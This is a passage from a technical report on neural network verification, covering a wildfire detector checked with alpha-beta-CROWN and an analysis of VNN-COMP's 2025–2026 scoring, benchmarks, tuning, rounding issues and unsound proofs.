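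The number of inputs explains part of the gap between the two properties. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the tool works by splitting the input box. Cutting the range of fire strengths into 100 pieces gives 100 boxes, while cutting the four blur ranges into 100 pieces each gives 100 million. The imitation network also adds 256 hidden units to every blur query.

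### What a 43.6% failure rate means

Ordinary training rewards correct answers on separate examples and does not compare one fire strength with another, so a detector may not learn that a stronger fire should not make it less confident. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in networks that predict quantities such as a car's fuel consumption, which should increase with weight. They found counterexamples for up to 50% of the data points in the fuel data and up to 98% in another data set, so 43.6% is not unusual by that standard.

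A fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 breaks the property but would hardly change a decision to raise the alarm, so the result does not mean that the detector misses 43.6% of strong fires. The results include the number of falls but not their size. The blur failures are fewer but potentially more serious, because if τ is the system's alarm threshold, each of the 212 counterexamples describes a fire that the system would miss.

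The same one-input query could check whether the confidence falls below τ at any strength from 1 to 2. Only the fixed number in the comparison would change, and the answer would be easier for a fire service to use.

An engineer could probably have found many of the intensity counterexamples without a verifier. With one input, running the detector at 1,001 evenly spaced strengths catches every fall that lasts for at least 0.002 of the range. Sampling could not have produced the 1,134 proofs, because it can't rule out a fall between the sampled strengths, however many there are.

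All these percentages apply to a set of recorded backgrounds with fire signals added by computer, not to real fires. A proof for one background does not cover any other. Neither property limits false alarms, so a detector that reported a fire everywhere with full confidence would pass both.

### Why the detector cannot simply be monotonic by design

The insulin researchers guaranteed monotonicity by restricting the signs of a network's weights. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) shows that networks with such restrictions can still approximate any monotonic function if they use suitable activation functions.

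The rule is hard to apply here because the detector's inputs are pixels rather than fire strength. Someone would have to decide which pixels may only raise the confidence as they get hotter. If the rule applied to every pixel, warming the cold ground around a small fire until the whole crop was as hot as the fire could never lower the confidence. A uniformly hot field would therefore score at least as high as the fire. A useful detector has to compare the centre with its surroundings, so some pixels must be able to lower the confidence.

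Restricting only the central pixels would avoid this, but convolutional layers apply the same weights everywhere in the image, so the team would need a different design. Sivaraman and colleagues also describe a correction applied while a network is running. For each prediction, a solver searches for a lower value of the monotonic input that gives a higher output, and the system uses the highest output the solver finds. This too requires the monotonic quantity to be an input, so with a real image the system would first have to work out which part of the signal is fire.

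Training with a penalty fits the problem better. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) alternates two steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty for every sampled point where the output slopes the wrong way.
2. Run a verifier. If it cannot prove monotonicity, increase the penalty and train again.

For the wildfire detector, the penalty would apply to the slope of the confidence with respect to s. A training program can calculate this slope because the program itself adds the fire signal. A proof for the training backgrounds would still not cover new backgrounds.

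### Proofs about an imitated blur

A blur proof applies to the imitation network's patches, not to the manufacturer's formula. The team tested the imitation on examples held out from training and found errors below the sensor's noise floor, the level of noise it always produces, so the team treats the difference as negligible.

This argument has two gaps. First, small errors on test examples do not bound the largest error over the whole range of blur, a weakness of testing that verification is meant to overcome. Second, an error the size of the noise is harmless only if the detector does not react to changes that small, which is a local robustness property that the blur queries don't check.

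Wu, Tagomori and colleagues had used learned networks in the same way in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), to represent blur, fog and changes in brightness. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the learned network and that, as with the generated road views, someone has to examine a counterexample to see which of the two networks is wrong.

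For veriFIRE, this check takes almost no computation because the exact formula exists. An engineer can put the counterexample's four numbers into the formula, insert the resulting patch into the background and run the detector once. If the confidence is still below τ, the failure is real, but a single run like this cannot confirm any of the 548 proofs.

One repair would be to prove that the imitation is never off by more than some δ in any pixel, and then let each of the 25 patch pixels vary by a further δ in the query. A proof would then hold for the exact formula. If δ were as large as the noise in those pixels, the proof would cover that noise too. But the query would have 29 inputs instead of four, and most of the four-input queries already time out.

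Other researchers avoid an imitation network altogether. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, treat blur as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. For a slight diagonal camera shake of strength z, a pixel keeps a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours get z/3 each. If the pixel has a value of 90 and the neighbours have 30 and 60, the blurred value is

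90·(1 − 2z/3) + (30 + 60)·z/3 = 90 − 30z.

Every pixel of a fixed image changes linearly with z in this way, so one added linear layer with one input represents the blur exactly. Their method proved most of the properties they tried for weak blur over small neighbourhoods, while an earlier method that let every pixel vary separately proved none on the same networks. Their method probably wouldn't reproduce the wildfire sensor's formula, because it blends a sharp image with a blurred one, whereas the formula changes the shape of the patch as the fire's position and the blur's width change.

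A method for camera movement looks more suitable. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from exact formulas for how each pixel changes when a camera moves in front of a flat surface. They fit straight lines above and below each formula at sampled points, then use a limit on its slope to calculate how far the formula could cross a line between those points. If the gap between formula and line changes by at most 5 per unit and the samples are 0.01 apart, the gap can differ by no more than 0.025 from its value at the nearest sample. Shifting the line by that amount makes it a valid bound everywhere.

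The blur formula would need its own limit on the slope, but the approach is otherwise the same. The resulting proofs would hold for the manufacturer's formula itself. Counterexamples would need to be replayed with the formula, because the bounds also allow some patches that it never produces.

The formula may also be easier to verify directly than the team suggests. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, and its method is part of alpha-beta-CROWN. If the tool supports every operation in the formula, the query could include the formula itself, although the tool would then no longer be guaranteed to reach an answer. The team plans to verify the imitation network in future work.

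### From the 2022 plan to use in development

*veriFIRE* reported no results in 2022, so the plan is the only baseline for judging the project's progress.

| | 2022 plan | 2026 work |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Marabou | alpha-beta-CROWN |
| Fire strength | any two strengths | one copy of the detector, strengths from 1 to 2 times the original |
| Backgrounds | individual ones, and all possible ones | 2,011 individual ones |
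| Sensor blur | not among the stated aims | tested, 62% undecided |
| Rest of the system | to follow | one detector verified, in a system with two networks |
| Verification tools | to be extended | existing tool, with the properties rewritten to suit it |

The largest omission is the global version of the first property, which would require the verifier to search over 1,250 background values as well as the fire's strength. In experiments by Sivaraman and colleagues on a much smaller problem, the solver added only a few seconds to a prediction when the data point was fixed, but took 48 minutes to search for the worst violation over all possible inputs.

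The researchers say they currently analyse counterexamples to find which backgrounds or fire patterns cause failures, and use the findings to guide the choice of additional training data and the retraining of the model. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that failures can inform retraining and redesign. When the verifier times out, they mainly adjust the input ranges and the verifier's settings.

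Unlike the cruise control researchers, they report no verification results for a retrained network, so the effect of the new data is unknown. Repeating the intensity queries would take about 126 hours of processor time at the reported average time per query, or a little over an hour on 100 processors.

The team reports no decision to release or approve the system based on these results. It calls the results a valuable milestone but says that verification needs more work, above all to handle larger networks, before it can become part of the standard development process.

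## The yearly verification competition as a measure of readiness

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020, and a company considering a verifier would probably look at the competition's rankings first. The organisers' stated goal is an objective comparison of the tools' scalability and speed, and they do not present the rankings as a test of readiness.

### How the competition works

The competition calls a query an "instance", which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Its proposer chooses the time limits, which may total at most six hours. Two benchmarks exceeded this cap in 2026: ml4acopf, from the power grid research, and LinearizeNN, whose time limits totaled 15 hours.

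Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The other two have fewer processors, but one has an Nvidia V100 GPU and the other an A10G. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the A10G machine.

A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong one costs 150, and a timeout earns nothing. A tool that is right with probability p therefore gains from guessing only if

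10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above 93.75%. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. This gives a benchmark with 12 queries the same weight as one with 1,080.

The results tables also show that no tool scores below zero on a benchmark, so once a tool's points are negative, further mistakes do not lower its score. In 2026 a new tool called Agate received −97,530 points on safeNLP, the benchmark of medical and chatbot questions, but its score there was zero.

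For most queries, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample through the network and reject the proof if the counterexample is valid. They therefore penalise a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, which decides the main ranking. Those with fewer votes, but at least one, go into the extended track. The organisers introduced this split in 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

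### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 queries in 2025 and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in 2026. It leaves out four tools that were new in 2026. "Errors" includes counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check.

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Solved 2025 | Errors 2025 | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Solved 2026 | Errors 2026 |
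|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
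| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition in 2025 and 2026, solving 95% of the queries in the first year and 94% in the second. It also earned the maximum of 600 points in the 2026 extended track. The next three tools in the 2026 ranking all split a query into cases, as complete verifiers do. Agate made 955 errors in 2026, more than all the other tools combined. Its developer attributed the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

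Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, to show how many queries need no advanced methods. It first runs a gradient attack to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the network's output over the whole input region, and stops without an answer if they do not settle the property. It never splits the problem into smaller cases, so it is incomplete.

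Even so, SuperSimple solved 46% of the queries on a machine without a GPU. More than half of the solved queries came from safeNLP, and without that benchmark its share falls to 32%. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. A developer who only wants to find failures can therefore find most of them with a simple attack, but proofs usually require a more advanced tool.

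Kaulen also wants to use the baseline to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 queries in MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers, so MalBeWare can no longer distinguish an excellent tool from a basic one. SuperSimple solved no queries in eight other benchmarks.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck took second place in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software created mainly by instructing an AI. It combines established methods, such as bound propagation, star sets and MILP, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. They describe it as a decision procedure, which would make it a complete verifier.

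Vibecheck scored 97% as many points as the winner and made no errors in the regular track. The same university's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. If a small team can build a competitive verifier in two months, a company could probably have one built for its own type of network, even if that network uses operations that existing tools do not support.

A tool's competition result is weaker evidence that its code is correct. Benchmarks from earlier years are public, so a developer or a coding agent can test a new tool on them and fix whatever goes wrong. A company's network may contain a combination of layers that none of these benchmarks covers. This limitation applies to every tool in the competition, but it matters more when perhaps no one has read all of the tool's code.

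### What a score of 100 means

A benchmark score of 100 marks the best result among the tools, even if that tool left some queries unsolved. On the traffic-sign benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 100 without a single proof because it found the most counterexamples, 43 in 2025 and 36 in 2026. No tool proved a sign classifier robust in either year.

A tool's score can also drop when its results barely change. On a benchmark of vision transformers, which classify images, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 125 of 200 queries in 2025 and scored 100. In 2026 it solved 123 and scored 61.5, because another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200.

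Engineers can therefore use the ranking to decide which tool to try first, but not to predict whether that tool will settle a particular query. Most of the wildfire project's blur queries, for example, timed out even with the winning tool.

### Who proposes the benchmarks

Ladner and colleagues describe all 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 except MalBeWare. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of them, one with researchers at Northeastern University. Stony Brook proposed three, and the developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple proposed one each. More than half of the regular track therefore came from groups that also entered a tool.

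Teams that propose benchmarks and vote on them could favour problems that suit their own tools. The scores of the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, show no sign of this. It had the top score on all 17 benchmarks that its team is not known to have proposed, but averaged only 92 on the seven that its team did propose.

Only one of the 23 benchmarks came from a company, the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace, and none is known to have come from a company outside aviation. The six benchmarks in the extended track have no descriptions, although one has Collins Aerospace in its name.

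The Collins benchmark was the only regular benchmark known to come from industry, and its properties are closer to engineering requirements than most. Its networks predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties require, for example, that the prediction stay stable when some sensor readings change by 5 to 40%, or that it fall in an expected range under given conditions. The benchmark was also one of the easiest, with seven tools solving all 62 queries.

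VNN-COMP invites anyone to propose benchmarks based on important real-world problems, but the organisers publish all the networks and properties, which may deter companies. Elbit's wildfire team, for example, kept its sensor's operating ranges confidential. MathWorks and SafeIntelligence supported the competition in another way, by paying for its computing in 2026.

### Smaller networks and filtered queries

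Several proposers changed their networks to make verification possible, as with the reduced YOLO detector and the single network that replaced a learned index. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, use a non-standard kind of normalisation, and classify about 60% of test images correctly on a ten-class task. In a benchmark on the stability of a drone's controller, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion so that the verifier only has to handle ReLUs.

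These changes make sense in a competition, because a network that no tool can handle is useless for comparing tools. But the results do not apply to the original networks.

One benchmark uses the full-size VGG-16, a well-known image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes. The queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only a few inputs vary, most units in even a very large network may already be fixed as on or off, so the result is less remarkable than the network's size suggests.

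Benchmark proposers also filter the queries. For two image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed queries that basic bound propagation could prove, because these would not distinguish between the tools. For the vision transformers, the team also removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample. NeuralSAT's developers rewrite networks to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function.

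The effect of such selection is easiest to measure on a benchmark of image classifiers that Kaulen proposed for 2026. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. He then chose 60 queries for the competition, including 18 (30%) that had timed out. In the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 63% of them, compared with 95% of the full set, though it also had less time for each query.

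An engineer with these six classifiers would therefore have a much easier task than the competition result suggests. A benchmark of mostly easy queries would have the opposite problem, making the task look easier than it is. Neither kind of benchmark can be used to estimate how many of a company's own queries a tool would settle.

### Time limits and tuning

Many of the time limits result from the cap of six hours, or 21,600 seconds, as these examples show.

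| Benchmark | Queries | Limit per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 21,600 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 116 s | 21,576 s |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 21,600 s |

The original checks of the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. safeNLP uses 1,080 queries, selected at random to fit the competition schedule. The CORA team instead set an average limit of 30 seconds to encourage fast tools, because it considers waiting days for a single answer hard to justify in safety-critical work.

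The cap is meant to limit computing costs. The time limits in both tracks add up to 147.5 hours in 2026, so the thirteen tools could have used more than 1,900 hours of machine time if each had entered every benchmark and used all the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues mention the high cost of the cloud machines and may move the competition elsewhere.

A company might need an answer in a few minutes or be able to wait a week, so a tool that is slow by the competition's standards could still be useful. Researchers checking a glucose predictor, for example, waited 16 days for one proof.

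Teams may also adjust their tools to each benchmark. The timetable in Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) left them about seven weeks from the deadline for new benchmarks on 8 May to the deadline for final tool scripts on 30 June. To limit overfitting, proposers must supply a program that generates new queries from a random seed. In 2025, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final queries. Teams can still prepare for a particular network under these rules, though not for a particular image.

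NNV's developers choose a method for each benchmark. The alpha-beta-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything else. NeuralSAT solved 78% of the queries in 2026, and its developers say it needs no tuning.

In the competition, the people who wrote a tool usually choose its settings. Some tuning is realistic, since a company could also spend weeks adapting a verifier to its network. But an engineer who runs the same program with default settings may get fewer answers, and the competition does not measure the difference. The organisers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future years.

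### Two contradictory verdicts can both earn points

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each sum is 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. CPUs and GPUs keep more digits, but they often add numbers in different orders. A counterexample that barely breaks a property on one machine may therefore satisfy it on another.

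The organisers first noticed this problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results. For the set used in the ranking, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance. For the other, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

The choice of rule made little difference to the winner, but the number of errors rose from 62 under the exact rule to 495 with the tolerance. SobolBox, whose sampling cannot give valid proofs, accounts for most of the increase. On safeNLP in 2025, it earned points for 795 "proofs" under the exact rule. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries and found that at most 433 of the properties held. The organisers therefore gave points for both a proof and a counterexample on at least 362 queries.

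NNV benefited in the same way on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries, but alpha-beta-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflicted with a counterexample. NNV came first with a score of 100 under the exact rule, but its score fell to zero when the organisers applied the tolerance and counted 19 errors.

For 2026 the organisers tightened the check on counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run it through the network on a processor with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot be used to penalise another tool's proof.

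The new rule makes the check repeatable, but tools can still earn points for contradictory verdicts. On the cruise control benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each found at least one for a property that alpha-beta-CROWN had reported as proved. None of the three lost any points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases can depend on numerical details.

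An engineer can avoid most of these cases by adding a margin to the property. If a car's controller must keep an output above zero, the verifier can check that it stays above 0.001. If the proof is valid, rounding errors smaller than the margin cannot bring the output on the device down to zero.

The stricter rule probably also explains most of NeuralSAT's errors on safeNLP, which rose from none in 2025 to 86 in 2026. The organisers accepted 645 of its counterexamples in 2025 and 573 in 2026. Adding the 86 errors to the 573 gives 659, close to the 2025 figure, which suggests that most of the errors were counterexamples that failed the new check. The properties they were meant to disprove may well be false. Without the 86 penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth under the competition's scoring formula.

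### Queries with known answers

To catch wrong proofs, the organisers need false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. The alpha-beta-CROWN team built SoundnessBench for this purpose, training its networks to have counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks usually miss. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the correct verdict is known for each one.

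In the 2025 competition, every property in SoundnessBench was false, so all 18 proofs that CORA reported and all 12 that NeuralSAT reported were wrong. The ranking rule penalised none of them, and CORA scored 36 on the benchmark from wrong proofs alone. Kaulen and colleagues wrote that they would explore using known answers to judge the tools, and Ladner and colleagues list the same plan again for future competitions.

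The 2026 version of the benchmark has 60 queries. Some of the properties seem to be true, since five tools agree on 14 proofs. Vibecheck came first with 53 correct verdicts and no errors. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose own team made the benchmark, would have come first without its one error, which was its only error in the regular track. NeuralSAT made eight errors.

Most benchmarks offer no such protection. In 2024 the alpha-beta-CROWN team found that Marabou, an otherwise complete and widely used tool, had given unsound verdicts on the vision transformers. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, which reported no counterexample in cases where one was expected.

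In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs on the same benchmark, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, although it solved less than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 queries and had ten errors on other benchmarks. ACT may have found a much better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The results don't show which, because the benchmark's proposers removed the images for which their attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound tools.

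A checkable proof would settle whether a tool is right when it reports that a property holds. A tool that uses branch and bound could save the list of cases it considered and the numbers used to compute each bound. A much simpler program could then confirm that the cases cover the whole region and recompute every bound. Marabou can already produce such certificates for some networks. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, but for now a tool only has to report that the property holds.

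### What a readiness test would need

A readiness test would start with a network that an organisation wants to run, rather than with problems that show differences between tools, as the competition does. A grid operator, for example, would supply its own full-size security classifier, the operating ranges and the condition that the classifier must meet. The test would include every query needed to cover those ranges, or a random sample of those queries, with no filtering for difficulty.

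The operator would also have to set an absolute pass mark in advance, so a verifier would not pass merely by ranking first among thirteen tools. The operator might require proofs for 99% of the queries within 24 hours, and conventional calculations wherever the verifier times out. The time limit would depend on how soon the operator needs the classifier after retraining it.

The operator's own engineers would run the tool, because they will later have to use it without its developers' help. To check the verdicts, they could hide some known failures among the queries and require a certificate for every proof. They would replay each counterexample on the hardware that will run the classifier and account for that hardware's rounding in the proofs.

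Even then, the test would only show whether the tool can answer the operator's questions, not whether a "secure" label means a secure grid.

Part of the infrastructure for such a test already exists. In 2026 the organisers published the software that installs the verifiers, runs them on a set of benchmarks and collects the results. They released it so that teams could test their entries without using the competition's budget, but a company could also use it to compare verifiers on its own servers and keep its network private.
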